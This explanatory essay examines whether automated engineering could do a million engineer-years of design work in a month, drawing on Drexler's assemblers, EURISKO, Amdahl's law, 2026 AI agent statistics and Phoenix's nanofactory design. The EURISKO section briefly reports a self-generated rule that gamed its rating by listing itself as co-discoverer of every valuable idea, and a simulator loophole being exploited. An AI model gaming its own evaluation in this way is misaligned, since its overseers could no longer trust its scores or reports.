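# Automated engineering design and the claim of a million years of design work in a month

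## What is the claim, and where does it come from?

Automated engineering is design work in which a computer generates candidate designs, tests them by calculation and keeps the better ones. An ordinary drafting program only records a human engineer's decisions. Since the 1980s, several writers on nanotechnology have argued that automated engineering will change the pace of technology as a whole. In their argument, computers first become able to design things, and then come to do it far faster than people. The computers or their owners then use that speed to design one product in particular, the assembler, a molecular machine that could make better computers and better assemblers.

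The claim is sometimes stated as a million years of human design work in a month. Each year is an engineer-year, the work of one engineer, eight hours a day for a year. The figure is best read as a calculation rather than a quotation. In *Engines of Creation* (1986), K. Eric Drexler estimated that advanced machines would do engineering about a million times faster than people. At that speed, several machines working side by side would do a million engineer-years of work in a month.

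### What an assembler would be

An assembler would build objects by placing atoms or small molecules under programmed control. Nobody has built one. A human hair contains more than a million billion atoms, as Friedman (2008) points out in *Very Small Legos*, and apart from some recent experiments, everything people make consists of enormous conglomerations of atoms. From flint axes to silicon chips, people have instead made things by chipping, heating and etching large numbers of atoms at once, which Drexler called bulk technology.

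He cited the ribosome, the part of a living cell that makes proteins, as proof that something better could exist. It reads a strand of RNA much as an old machine tool read punched tape, and links amino acids in the order the strand specifies. In *The Return of the Krell Machine*, an essay on nanotechnology and machine intelligence, Harris (2001) compares the assembler with enzymes, the catalysts of the cell. Most enzymes do one chemical job, but an assembler could do many, because it would take instructions about which atoms and bonds to look for, and these could change as it moved along the molecule. It could not turn lead into gold, because it would control only chemistry. The strength of chemical bonds would limit its speed, and it would need constant error correction.

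Most versions of the proposal also have the assembler copy itself. MIT Technology Review's *It's a Small, Small, Small, Small World* describes the assembler as a programmable, self-copying manufacturing device. In a talk to a software company, Walker (1990, *Nanotechnology in Manufacturing*) gave an example that shows why copies are wanted. One vacuum tube has about 10²³ atoms. A machine that added one atom per second would take about three million billion years to build it, but machines that repeatedly doubled their number could share the work.

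In the 1980s Drexler used "nanotechnology" for this whole programme, but others soon applied the word to different work. In a new edition of the book in 2006, he recalled that researchers on thin coatings, small particles and advanced transistors found interest in their work multiplying once they used the term. "Atomically precise manufacturing" is a narrower phrase for making things in which every atom has a specified place. Assemblers are one proposed way of doing so.

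### Why Drexler expected computers to do the designing

Engineers can design and simulate a product before the tools to build it exist. Drexler called this design-ahead, and it explains why he cared so much about software. If designs accumulate while laboratories are still working towards a first assembler, that assembler will make it possible to build all of them at once. Automated engineering would shorten the search for a workable assembler and increase the number of designs ready when one is built.

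Some history supports the idea that a lack of theory can delay hardware. Engineers understood the electrical relay in the 1820s and the idea of a mechanical computer with a stored program a few years later, but relay computers came much later, which MIT Technology Review attributes to the lack of a good theory of computation. Freitas and Merkle (2004) argue in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* that nobody is likely to build an assembler without a design for one. Design is therefore necessary, but it may not be the step that takes the most time.

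Chapter 5 of *Engines of Creation* asks whether computers could do such work. The usual test of machine intelligence was the one Alan Turing proposed in 1950. A machine passes if a person exchanging typed messages with it cannot tell it from a human being. Drexler thought this was the wrong test for forecasting technology. He separated technical AI, which deals with the physical world, from social AI, which deals with human minds. Turing's test measures social AI, so a system could fail it badly and still excel at engineering.

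Drexler expected an automated engineer to be easier to build than a machine that could pass for human. Such a machine would need a person's stock of experience, idiom and feeling, and it would have to convince judges who have spent their lives among people. A design system only has to propose a circuit or an airframe and test whether it works, and engineers in 1986 already had simulation programs that could do part of that testing. His reasoning rested on the view that minds produce order through variation and selection, as evolution does. If a simulator can score the variants, a computer can do the selecting. He thought such systems could take over design in stages, without a single great breakthrough. Engineers would first sketch designs for the system to refine, later let it choose parts and materials, and eventually state goals and pick among finished solutions.

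In Chapter 1 of the book, Drexler makes a similar argument about proteins. The best programs of the time could not predict how a long natural protein would fold, and some biochemists had little hope of designing proteins soon. Drexler replied that predicting how natural proteins fold is a problem for scientists, whereas engineers can limit themselves to chains that fold predictably. He could point to short chains, a few dozen links long, that already behaved as their designers had planned. In both chapters he replaces a hard general problem with an easier one that the engineer chooses. I think this is a good argument that automated design is possible, but a weaker one about how much it could achieve, since nobody knew how many useful designs were among the easy cases.

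He was right that conversation and engineering ability could develop separately in machines, but he got the order wrong. Language models could hold a convincing conversation by the early 2020s, when engineering software still handled only narrow pieces of a design.

### EURISKO

Marvin Minsky, the AI pioneer who wrote the foreword to *Engines of Creation*, compared long-range forecasting to building a tall, slender tower of reasoning, and asked for several separate supports for each important conclusion. Drexler supported his conclusion that computers would learn to design by citing computer-aided design in general, silicon compilers (programs that turn a description of a chip into a layout), and a program called EURISKO, which he discussed at greatest length.

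Douglas Lenat, a computer scientist at Stanford, wrote EURISKO as the successor to AM, a program that had explored elementary mathematics. Both programs used heuristics, rules of thumb that suggest what to try next and what to avoid. Some of EURISKO's heuristics could also propose new heuristics, rate the existing ones and discard the failures. But one rule the program created got the highest possible rating by listing itself as a co-discoverer of every valuable idea that turned up, and Lenat had to add more rules to remove rules that did this.

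EURISKO is best known for playing Trillion Credit Squadron, an offshoot of the science-fiction game Traveller. Each player designs a fleet of warships on a fixed budget, under about two hundred pages of rules on cost and performance, and fights the other players' fleets. Lenat gave EURISKO the rules, a starting set of heuristics and a program that simulated a battle between two fleets. Overnight, EURISKO designed fleets, fought them against each other in the simulator and adjusted its own rules based on the results. The simulator played the role of natural selection. In the morning, Lenat culled the designs and steered the program towards the promising ones.

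Lenat entered the resulting fleet in the American national tournament of 1981. It was a strange fleet of many small, almost immobile ships carrying many small weapons. The other players laughed at it, but it won every round, although nobody connected with the program had ever played the game before. The organisers changed the rules for 1982. Lenat and EURISKO won again with a different fleet, helped by a loophole that let a commander sink his own damaged ships, which would otherwise have slowed the rest. The organisers then told Lenat they would cancel the competition if he won a third time, and he stayed away.

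Drexler reports that Lenat gave himself about 60 per cent of the credit for this and the EURISKO program about 40 per cent. If the credit matched the share of the work, which is a crude assumption, such a program would make its user less than twice as fast.

Even the 40 per cent is hard to check, because nearly everything known about EURISKO comes from Lenat's papers. He did not release the code, which was found in an archive of old Stanford files only after his death in 2023, and no outside group reproduced the tournament result while he lived. There is reason to be cautious about AM too. In 1984 Graeme Ritchie and Keith Hanna examined Lenat's descriptions of the program and found no clear account of how it had made its discoveries. The same year Lenat and John Seely Brown conceded that AM owed much of its success to the programming language Lisp, in which a small change to a short program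 often yields another meaningful piece of mathematics.

For Drexler's purposes, though, the simulator matters more than the division of credit. A program can contain a game's complete rules, so a fleet that wins in simulation has a good chance of winning at the table. Simulations of molecules are approximations, and a search as thorough as the one that found the 1982 loophole will also find designs that work only because of errors in the simulation and fail in the laboratory.

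In *Nick Szabo's Papers and Concise Tutorials*, Szabo applied the EURISKO recipe directly to assemblers. He thought a genetic algorithm, which breeds and selects designs by analogy with evolution, could find many candidate designs for an assembler made of diamond-like carbon, and could produce machines orders of magnitude more complex than an engineer could design or fully understand. This would require fast and accurate simulation. He also doubted that a small self-copying machine exists among the possible designs, and if none does, no search would find one.

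Lenat left this line of work in 1984 for Cyc, a project to give a computer common sense by entering it by hand, one statement at a time. By 2005 Cyc held about 3 million statements, and Lenat told *New Scientist*, according to the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), that he expected a "singularity" in less than ten years. This runaway growth of machine intelligence did not happen in that time.

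### Good, Walker and Harris

The idea that machines might design better machines is older than nanotechnology. In 1965 the British statistician I. J. Good imagined an "ultraintelligent" machine that far surpasses any human being in every intellectual activity. Later writers speak of superintelligence, an AI system that far exceeds the best humans in nearly all intellectual work. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, Good reasoned that such a machine could design better ones, which could design better ones still. He called the result an intelligence explosion, and the first ultraintelligent machine "the last invention that man need ever make". Omohundro (2007) quotes this passage in a talk posted alongside *The Basic AI Drives*. Drexler's claim requires less at the start, since a system that can only do engineering would be enough to begin the loop. It requires more later,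 because his loop includes a factory.

John Walker, a founder of Autodesk, the company behind the drafting program AutoCAD, told the company's technology forum in May 1990 that design might become the most important part of nanotechnology. Drexler was in the audience. Walker's reasons were that viruses and ribosomes prove that molecular machines work, and that laboratories were advancing along several routes towards making new ones. Computer-aided design had been a convenience that saved money in most trades, but with molecules, he said, "if you can't model it, you can't build it." He had reason to be confident in computers, because a benchmark calculation that took a cheap personal computer close to an hour in 1982 took the newest machines of 1990 less than a third of a second.

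Walker also had a commercial motive, since by his own account he prepared the talk to win support for a deal over HyperChem, a molecular modelling program. He thought molecular engineering might begin within five years and self-copying machines might follow in the same year, which was far too early. Computers and modelling software have improved enormously since then, but no assembler has appeared, which is some evidence that he underestimated the difficulty of making things.

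A decade later Harris argued that whichever of nanotechnology and superintelligence arrives first, the other should follow at once. Nanotechnology, Harris reasoned, needs self-copying computers of molecular size, which could grow and wire themselves in three dimensions until they were complex enough for superintelligence. A computer much faster and smarter than people would, in turn, soon work out how to manipulate atoms with self-copying machines. Omohundro made much the same argument to a meeting of nanotechnology enthusiasts in 2007, but allowed a gap of a few years. He suggested that people could use molecular manufacturing to build computers powerful enough to model a human brain directly, or use AI to solve the last problems in developing molecular manufacturing.

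Neither direction is as quick as it sounds. More hardware does not supply the programs to run on it, as Harris half concedes when he says that a computer as powerful as a brain does not guarantee a human-equivalent mind. He also describes a chicken-and-egg problem with assemblers. They would be easy to make with molecular tools, but the first ones would require a laborious process of miniaturisation, with each generation of devices making the next, smaller one. A brilliant designer could plan that sequence, but someone or something would still have to carry it out.

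The emphasis has since changed. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2018) told an audience in London that for years one could talk about nanotechnology but not about advanced AI, and "now it's the other way around." In 1986 the main subject was the assembler, which AI would help bring about sooner. *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, on the site If Anyone Builds It, is mainly about smarter-than-human AI and uses molecular machines as an example of what it might invent.

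## How could one month hold a million years of design work?

The amount of design work that machines do in a month is a simple multiplication:

engineer-years per month = copies × speed-up factor × hours run ÷ hours in an engineer-year

The copies are machines or programs working side by side, and the speed-up factor is how many times faster than a human engineer each one works. An engineer-year is 2,920 hours, or eight hours a day for 365 days. A machine can run for all 720 hours of a 30-day month, so even at human speed it does about a quarter of an engineer-year, three times what a person does in the same month. It would take about 12 million human engineers to do a million engineer-years of work in a month.

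Many combinations of speed and number give a million. Drexler's has very few machines and enormous speed.

### Four machines at a million times human speed

Drexler derived his factor of a million by comparing the brain with electronics. Nerve signals travel at less than 100 metres per second, and signals in wires travel about a million times faster. Synapses, the junctions between nerve cells, respond in thousandths of a second, and the experimental electronic switches of the 1980s were about a hundred million times faster. He took the lower ratio and imagined a device with the structure of a brain but electronic parts.

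Heat was the main problem. Drexler assumed that a device a million times faster than a brain would also give off a million times as much heat, or 15 megawatts, in a block of sapphire the size of a coffee mug. About three tons of water a minute would have to flow through the block to cool it.

An engineer-year contains about 10.5 million seconds of work, so this machine would finish one roughly every ten seconds. At that rate, it would complete 259,200 engineer-years in 30 days, and about four machines, drawing 60 megawatts in total, would complete a million in a month. Each engineer-year would use about 42 kilowatt-hours of electricity, which costs a few dollars.

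Assemblers would have to build Drexler's block, so the system that designs the first assembler will have to run on slower hardware.

### Does fast switching mean fast thinking?

Drexler's estimate applies to a machine in which every synapse has its own piece of hardware. An ordinary processor switches billions of times a second, while a neuron fires at most a few hundred times, but the brain has something like a hundred trillion synapses working at once. The processor has far fewer circuits, which must take turns to do the equivalent work, and this uses up most of its speed advantage.

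Total operations per second are therefore a better guide than switching speed, though an imprecise one. In 2004 Freitas and Merkle estimated the human equivalent at 10 to 1,000 trillion operations per second, and cited other methods that gave estimates from 1 trillion to 100,000 trillion. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997, was already at the bottom of the wider range, but it could only play chess.

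The AI systems of 2026 are far slower than Drexler's device. A large language model produces text one fragment at a time, and for each fragment its chips fetch and multiply billions of stored numbers. Its speed depends heavily on how fast the chips can read those numbers from memory. These models commonly write tens of times faster than a person types, which is a useful gain but far short of a millionfold speedup. Writing speed is also a poor measure of engineering speed, since a model may write a great deal and still produce a bad design.

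Adding more chips speeds up a machine's thinking only up to a point, because signals take time to travel between them. Light needs about a microsecond to cross a hall 300 metres long. If each step of the machine's thinking needs results from all over the hall, and the comparable step in a brain takes a millisecond, the machine could think at most about a thousand times faster than a person, however fast its chips were. Drexler's block is small enough to avoid this limit. A company with halls full of ordinary chips can more easily get more work done by running more copies.

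### How many AI engineers could existing computers run?

About 4 million copies running day and night at human speed would do a million engineer-years of work in a month. At 50 times human speed, about 81,000 would be enough.

Whether computers could run 4 million copies depends on how much computing each copy needs. The 60 megawatts that would supply Drexler's four machines could run about 40,000 AI chips of the mid-2020s. Each chip does very roughly 1,000 trillion operations per second and draws about 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of the cooling and networking. On Freitas and Merkle's narrower range, those chips have the raw capacity of between 40,000 and 4 million human brains, and on the wider range, between 400 and 40 million. So 60 megawatts might already be enough for all 4 million copies, or might fall short by a factor of 10,000. These estimates assume that the chips are never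 idle and that the program uses them as efficiently as a brain uses its own hardware.

Forecasters also often argue that training a large model takes far more computing than running one copy of it, so a company that has just trained a model already has the machines to run a great many copies. This is a good reason to expect many copies once a capable model exists, but it doesn't establish how much of an engineer's job each copy can do.

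Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported in September 2026 that about 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on its most-used internal platform, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. An agent is a program built on a language model that carries out a task in many steps, for example by writing code, running it and fixing the errors. If each agent did the work of one engineer at human speed, 30,000 of them would do about 7,400 engineer-years in a month, and a million would take 135 such workforces. At 50 times human speed, they would do about 370,000 engineer-years, more than a third of a million.

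But an agent is not equivalent to an engineer. Anthropic rated its research and development work on a scale devised by the research group Epoch AI, which runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. Claude "leads" 26 per cent of the work, meaning that it can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude does not work without people in any of the areas Anthropic measured. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Claude collaborates with staff on about 90 per cent of their work, but on Epoch AI's scale collaboration can mean that a person directs the agent closely.

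Anthropic's monitoring figures also give a rough idea of the agents' pace. Its systems analysed more than a billion agent decisions in August, or about one every 80 seconds per agent if they came from the same 30,000 agents. This doesn't measure thinking speed, because one action may contain a page of code and some of the time is spent waiting for programs to finish. Still, the pace looks much closer to a busy programmer's than to that of Drexler's machine.

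OpenAI counts the hours its agents run instead of the number of agents. By mid-August 2026 its research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). That is 24.8 hours of running time across all agents for each eight-hour human day, as eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* explains. An hour an agent spends pursuing a mistake counts the same as an hour it spends solving the problem. People had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours. High-level planning was still a tiny part of what the agents wrote.

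Engineering projects also last much longer than the tasks on which anyone has tested agents. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures how many hours of human work are in the longest tasks a model can complete about half the time. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* cites METR's result for Claude Mythos Preview, which was at least 16 hours and near the limit of what METR could measure. An engineer-year is about 180 times as long as that. The true limit may be well above 16 hours, but the ability to do two days' work does not establish that an agent can do a year's work unsupervised.

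For these reasons, the number of agents is a poor guide to progress. *Takeoff speeds presentation at Anthropic* urges AI companies to track the pace of progress directly and to measure their employees' productivity with surveys and controlled trials. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that METR examined Anthropic's internal data in late 2026 and estimated that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as a year earlier.

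### Do the years add up?

In the formula, a million engineer-years counts as the same amount of work however the machines divide it. This holds only for parallel work, where the parts do not depend on each other. In serial work, each step needs the result of the step before. A thousand engineers can check a thousand separate drawings in the time one engineer takes to check one, but they cannot correct the faults in a prototype until someone has designed it.

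Computer scientists express the limit as Amdahl's law. If 5 per cent of a job is serial, extra workers can never make the job more than 20 times faster, because that 5 per cent still takes just as long. For extra workers to make a one-year project a million times faster, the serial part would have to take less than about half a minute. The same law applies when machines speed up only some of the steps. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*, human review of code has become the bottleneck at Anthropic. In one of the company's scenarios for the future, in which people still set the direction, 100 employees could do the work of 10,000 or even 100,000. Even 100,000 is far short of the 12 million people needed to do a million years of work in a month.

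Large groups also slow themselves down. Fred Brooks, who managed the development of a huge operating system at IBM, wrote in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975) that adding people to a late software project makes it later. Experienced staff have to stop work to train the newcomers, and everyone has more people to keep informed. Ten people form 45 pairs who may need to talk, and a thousand people form almost half a million. AI copies avoid some of this because each new copy starts with the same general training, but it still has to learn the current state of the project and fit its work with everyone else's.

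Charles Jones, an economist, included a similar effect in his models of economic growth in the 1990s. In simplified form:

new ideas per year = δ × L^λ × A^φ

Here L is the number of researchers, A is the stock of existing knowledge and δ is a constant. The exponent φ reflects how much past discoveries make new ones easier or harder. The exponent λ reflects what economists call "stepping on toes", the waste when people working at the same time duplicate each other's work. If λ is 1, a thousand times more researchers produce a thousand times more ideas per year. If λ is 0.75, they produce about 180 times more, and if it is 0.5, about 32 times more.

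Nobody knows the right value of λ for AI engineers. It is hard to measure even for people, because slow progress may come from duplicated work or from ideas becoming harder to find, and growth figures alone do not separate the two. 0.5 is only an example, but it shows how much can depend on whether the million years come from faster engineers or from more of them. Every row below contains the same million engineer-years. The last column applies the exponent to the number of copies but not to their speed.

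| Speed-up factor | Copies needed | Work by each copy in the month | Progress, in years of work by one engineer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 million | 3 months | 500 |
| 50 | 81,000 | 12 years | 3,500 |
| 1,000 | 4,100 | 250 years | 16,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 4 | 250,000 years | 500,000 |

Jones's exponent describes research across a whole economy, so applying it down to a single engineer is a stretch. Small teams often achieve more than their members would separately, because people specialise, so the table probably exaggerates the loss. But speed would still have an advantage over numbers at any exponent below 1.

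Speed has this advantage because duplication comes from working at the same time. If two engineers start the same calculation on the same morning, one of them wastes the effort. A single engineer working a thousand times faster does the calculation once and moves on, and each step can use everything learned in the earlier ones. Copies working at human speed, however many there are, have only one month in which to learn from each other's results.

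The faster mind escapes only part of the penalty, though. If ideas get harder to find as the easy ones run out, they get harder for a fast thinker too. It also has to wait for anything that does not speed up with it, such as an experiment. And it has only one set of habits and blind spots. A thousand copies of one model may all make the same mistake, and they could duplicate each other's work even more than human engineers do, since engineers with different training will try different things.

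There is also a reasonable argument that copies of a program can share research better than people, because they can read each other's notes in full and at great speed, and have no careers to protect by keeping results private. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an Anthropic experiment in which nine agents worked on an AI safety problem, proposing hypotheses, running experiments and sharing their findings in a common forum. In 800 hours of combined running time, they closed 97 per cent of the performance gap that the task measured. Two human researchers closed 23 per cent in a week. If the two people worked 40 hours each, the agents put in ten times as many hours and got about four times the result. The experiment shows that a small group of agents can share a research problem productively, at least when there is a numerical score to aim for. It does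 not give a value for λ, because agents and people differ in skill and nobody can close more than 100 per cent of a gap.

The computing for that experiment cost roughly $18,000, or $22.50 per agent-hour. At that rate, a million engineer-years would cost about $66 billion, even if an agent accomplished as much in an hour as an engineer. Drexler's four machines would use a few million dollars' worth of electricity.

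Some design work divides almost perfectly among many computers. A million computers can each test a different candidate in a simulator, the way EURISKO tested its fleets, without waiting for one another. But the returns diminish. If the quality of the candidates follows a bell curve, the best of a thousand will on average be about 3.2 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of a million about 4.9. A thousand times more work therefore increases the best candidate's lead over the average by only about half. A search that uses its failures to choose later candidates can do better, but it is partly serial because those candidates depend on earlier results.

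AI research offers some estimates of how much faster thinking would speed up progress if other things stayed the same. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* guesses that AI progress would double if the staff did their own work about five times faster. The author understands a model by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, to put the figure at around eight. An estimate by Anthropic puts it at about forty, which the author thinks is far too high. On a curve like Jones's, these figures would give exponents of about 0.43, 0.33 and 0.19. They are guesses about one field, in which researchers compete for scarce computers to run their experiments, so they can't reliably be extended to a factor of a million. But all three suggest that progress rises much more slowly than thinking speed.

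How much this matters depends on what the million years are for. If the goal is a catalogue of separate products, each of which takes one engineer three months, then 4 million copies working at three times human speed could design them all in a month and hardly interfere with each other. This is close to what Drexler had in mind when he imagined designs piling up before the first assembler was built. The assembler itself is a single machine whose many parts must fit together, so its designers must settle some questions before they can start on others. If it needs ten years of such decisions in sequence, no number of copies working at human speed could finish it in a month. Copies working at 120 times human speed just could, provided they never had to stop and build anything.

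## How would automated design and assemblers speed each other up?

In practice, engineers have to stop to build things and wait for test results. Drexler expected assemblers to remove most of this waiting, so that automated design and assemblers would speed each other up. In his scenario, design software first helps people design an assembler. While laboratories are still trying to build it, engineers use the same software to design things it could make. Once the assembler works, it copies itself and builds those things, including computers far faster than any before. The new computers run faster design systems, which design better assemblers and computers. This continues until the products reach the limits that natural law sets on how strong, fast or small a device can be.

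*From Feynman to Nanofactories*, an overview from the Foresight Institute, which Drexler co-founded, makes the same argument in terms of cost. A nanofactory is a proposed desktop-scale factory in which many molecular fabricators work together to make large products. It would make goods for little more than the price of raw materials and energy, so design might become the largest remaining cost. Software that does engineering thousands of times faster than human teams would lower that cost, and nanofactories would supply the cheap, powerful computers to run it.

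### Designing before the tools exist

Design-ahead can begin before automated engineering exists. Drexler expected human engineers to do it with computer models of molecules, once a well-funded project made the assembler look imminent. Because their models would be inexact, they would leave generous margins for error and prepare alternatives in case the first design failed. He doubted that rival companies and countries would wait for a working assembler before they started designing.

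Drexler's historical example was Leonardo da Vinci, who drew workable ball bearings about three hundred years before anyone could make them. Leonardo could trust those drawings because he understood geometry and leverage, but his flying machines could never have worked, because nobody in his time could calculate the forces on a wing. Drexler argued that molecular machines are like the bearings, since physicists already know the laws that govern ordinary matter. The comparison is fair for gears and rods, whose behaviour engineers can calculate with some margin. It is weaker for the chemical reactions an assembler would use to place atoms, which are very hard to calculate even when the laws are known. Leonardo's drawings also did nothing to speed the development of precise metalworking, so although having designs ready makes a new tool more useful when it arrives, the tool may still take centuries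 to develop.

The designers also have to guess what the assembler will be able to do. If the first one handles only carbon and hydrogen, a design that needs metal atoms will have to wait or change. An automated engineering system that can do a million engineer-years of work could help by preparing a version of each product for every plausible assembler.

### Why instant design only halves the time

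Suppose a project takes 24 months, with 12 months of design, 6 of building and 6 of testing. If only the design gets faster, the new total is:

total time = design time ÷ speed-up factor + building time + testing time

If design becomes a million times faster, it takes about half a minute, but the project still takes a year. Design was half of the work, so by Amdahl's law, eliminating it can at most double the project's speed.

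The result is very different if building and testing also get faster. The table below compares the original project with versions in which building and testing take one day each.

| Time spent on design | Time spent on building and testing | Total | Times faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 12 months | 24 months | 1 |
| Almost none | 12 months | 12 months | 2 |
| 12 months | 2 days | Just over 12 months | 2 |
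| 1 week (50 times human speed) | 2 days | 9 days | About 80 |
| Almost none | 2 days | 2 days | 365 |

Fast design alone makes the project twice as fast, and so does fast building and testing alone. Together they make it 365 times as fast. A month then holds 15 complete cycles of design, building and testing, and each cycle can use the results of the one before. This is the best reason to think that assemblers and automated engineering would be worth much more together than apart.

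But the first assembler gets none of this help, because its designers have to build and test it with ordinary laboratory equipment. If they need ten prototypes in succession, and each takes a year to build and test, the project will last at least ten years. Even if they did a million engineer-years of design in the first month, they would still need a year to build and test the first prototype.

The model is too rigid in treating the amount of building and testing as fixed. Lu (2026), in *Modernizing Amdahl’s Law*, points out that the original law similarly takes the division between serial and parallel work as given. Designers with almost unlimited time could simulate each prototype more thoroughly, or choose a design that is easier to build. A forum comment that defends Amdahl's law, *Couldn’t the Amdahl’s Law argument work in the opposite direction*, concedes that excellent choices of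 experiments could make up for some of the time lost in running them. If better design reduced the ten prototypes to two, the project would take about two years. That would be a much larger gain than instant design alone, but it depends on how far calculation can replace experiment.

The proportions also vary by field. Benjamin Jones (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, finds that the benefit of AI in any area depends on the share of research tasks it performs, its productivity at those tasks and the strength of the bottlenecks. *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality* (2025) guesses that perhaps 90 per cent of the bottleneck in pure mathematics is thinking and routine mathematical labour, which would allow a tenfold speed-up. An assembler project would be more like laboratory science, where legal agreements between universities can take many months and revisions after peer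 review can take years, according to *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)*. Assemblers would not shorten those delays either.

### Sixty-nine billion copies in ten hours

To get building times down to minutes or hours, Drexler needed enormous numbers of assemblers, which is why he wanted them to copy themselves.

In Chapter 4, Drexler describes an assembler arm of about a million atoms. A complete self-copying machine would need several arms, a reader for its instruction tape, some chemical processors and a small computer. He estimated the total at less than 150 million atoms, then assumed a billion to be safe. He also assumed that the machine would handle a million atoms per second, close to the rate at which a fast enzyme processes molecules. At that speed, it would copy itself in 1,000 seconds, or about 17 minutes.

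Ten hours contain 36 periods of 1,000 seconds, so the original machine alone would make 36 copies. If every copy also makes copies, the number of machines doubles each period and reaches 2³⁶, or about 69 billion. Drexler's figure is "over 68 billion".

All 69 billion would together weigh only about a milligram if made mostly of carbon. If the doubling continued, they would weigh a ton after about 18 hours. In less than two days they would outweigh the Earth, although, as Drexler says, they would run out of chemicals long before that.

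Reliability matters more than copying speed. Machines that took a hundred times as long to copy themselves would still reach a total mass of a ton in about eleven weeks. Chris Phoenix's *Design of a Primitive Nanofactory* (2003) discusses an assembler, designed by Ralph Merkle, that makes two copies of itself and is destroyed in releasing them. If half of the copies failed, the population would never grow. Phoenix concludes that such a machine must make no more than one error in 25 million operations, and that the limit is probably closer to one in a billion.

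Assemblers need no new design to copy themselves, since each one only follows the tape it already has. Once there is a ton of assemblers, their owners can load a different tape and make a ton of something else in about the same time. The new product needs its own design, which can be made in advance. Drexler expected assemblers to build experimental apparatus the size of a living cell within minutes, and to run a million ordinary experiments at once. That would greatly shorten testing, except where each experiment depends on the one before it.

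Building large products one layer of atoms at a time would be slow. Drexler imagined a flat sheet of assembler arms working this way and found that it would take more than a year to build a slab one metre thick. Arms fast enough to finish in a day might overheat and wreck the machinery. He proposed that small machines make many blocks at the same time and larger machines put them together.

### Phoenix's nanofactory

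Phoenix, the research director of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, turned this idea into a fairly detailed factory design. He assumed that someone had already built a fabricator, a programmable assembler about 200 nanometres across that could copy itself. He designed the rest of the factory around it without specifying how it worked.

Each fabricator in Phoenix's factory makes one block about its own size, with up to 1.4 billion atoms. Small cranes join eight blocks into a cube twice as wide, larger cranes join eight of those cubes, and so on, until the product is about 10 centimetres across and weighs up to 4 kilograms. The factory would be a little under a metre wide but weigh less than 10 kilograms, because most of it is empty space. Radiation would destroy some fabricators, so they work in groups of nine, including one spare.

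All the fabricators work at the same time, and moving and joining the blocks takes only seconds, so a whole product takes about as long to make as a single block. Phoenix estimated the time for a block from Merkle's assembler, which would need 28 hours to place a billion atoms. Much of that time came from Merkle's method of sending instructions as pressure pulses through a fluid. With a better method, the mechanism could run about ten times faster, which gives a production cycle of roughly three hours. Phoenix called this figure "plausible, though not defensible", because nobody had a detailed design for a fabricator.

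The factory has to grow from a single fabricator. Engineers would supply the first one with electricity through carbon nanotubes and with chemicals through very fine glass needles. It would build two fabricators side by side in a shared shell, which would build a device with four, and so on. Phoenix counts the production cycles as follows:

- Twelve doublings, at two cycles each, produce 4,096 fabricators in 24 cycles.
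- These build the first production module in 3 cycles. A module has a computer and 8,192 working fabricators, plus spares.
- Another 44 doublings produce the full factory of about 18 trillion modules. Each takes at least 5 cycles, because the factory must also make walls, cranes and spare parts, so this stage takes at least 220 cycles.

The total is about 250 cycles, and Phoenix allows for up to 300. At three hours per cycle, he estimates a minimum of about 40 days. That is little more than a month, even though his factory doubles only about every 15 hours in the last stage, compared with every 17 minutes for Drexler's replicator.

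But 40 days is only the fabrication time if every design works the first time. Phoenix says nobody can estimate the full time with any certainty, because engineers will also have to debug and redesign the devices. The sequence has about 60 devices, so debugging would add two months if each device took a day, or five years if each took a month.

Phoenix had reason to hope for the shorter end of that range, because most of the devices are larger versions of the one before, and engineers who can build a new version in hours can debug it much as programmers debug software. He used this argument to answer Kaehler's 1996 objection that the need to test each new product and technique would prevent any sudden jump in technology. The answer is fairly convincing for the last 44 doublings, which repeat one basic plan, but weaker for the first few devices. If a machine 200 nanometres wide stopped, engineers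 would have to work out why, perhaps with an electron microscope whose beam could damage it.

The 40 days also start from a working fabricator, and Phoenix says his paper does not address how hard it would be to make one. He does show that the step from assembler to factory may be short compared with the one from nothing to assembler.

Once there are many nanofactories, energy would limit their growth. By Phoenix's figures, a one-gigawatt power station could supply enough energy to make about 12,000 of them a day. The number made per day would rise only as fast as people, or the factories, built more power stations.

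### How intelligent does the designer have to be?

No step in the loop strictly requires superintelligence. People with good design software could design the first assembler, if an assembler is possible, and prepare designs for it to build. Copying the assembler requires only instructions. Phoenix thought engineers of 2003 could design his whole factory except the fabricator. People could even design the faster computers in advance. The mechanical nanocomputer in Phoenix's factory, which he took from Drexler's later work, uses only a few types of part in many arrangements.

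The step from faster computers back to better assemblers is harder, because the software has to do an engineer's whole job. If a person had to check every design, those checks would soon limit the speed of the process. A one-day review would lengthen the two-day cycle to three days, reducing the number of cycles in a month from 15 to 10. The software would have to work very fast and without supervision, but it could be useless at everything except engineering and so fall well short of superintelligence.

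Drexler admitted that nobody could confidently predict when programmers would produce genuine AI, since it would require new science. His alternative, like Omohundro's later one, was to copy the brain. Researchers could map it cell by cell with molecular machines, without understanding how it thinks, but they would need assemblers first.

So far, fast AI systems have come before assemblers. As of 2026, they run on ordinary chips, while no assembler exists. The loop therefore no longer depends on assemblers to supply the first fast designers. Superintelligence would be most useful at the start of the loop, if it could design an assembler with fewer prototypes.

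AI research is a loop of this kind, in which software helps design better software and nobody has to build a factory in between. For Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025), interviewers asked five researchers at leading AI companies to imagine each employee replaced by 30 digital copies that think 30 times faster than a person, which gives 900 times as much thinking. The interviews still suggested that computing power for experiments was a likely bottleneck. Assemblers could relieve it by making more computers, but Trammell's *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026) warns that doubling every input to research might not double the pace of progress, because some work would be duplicated.

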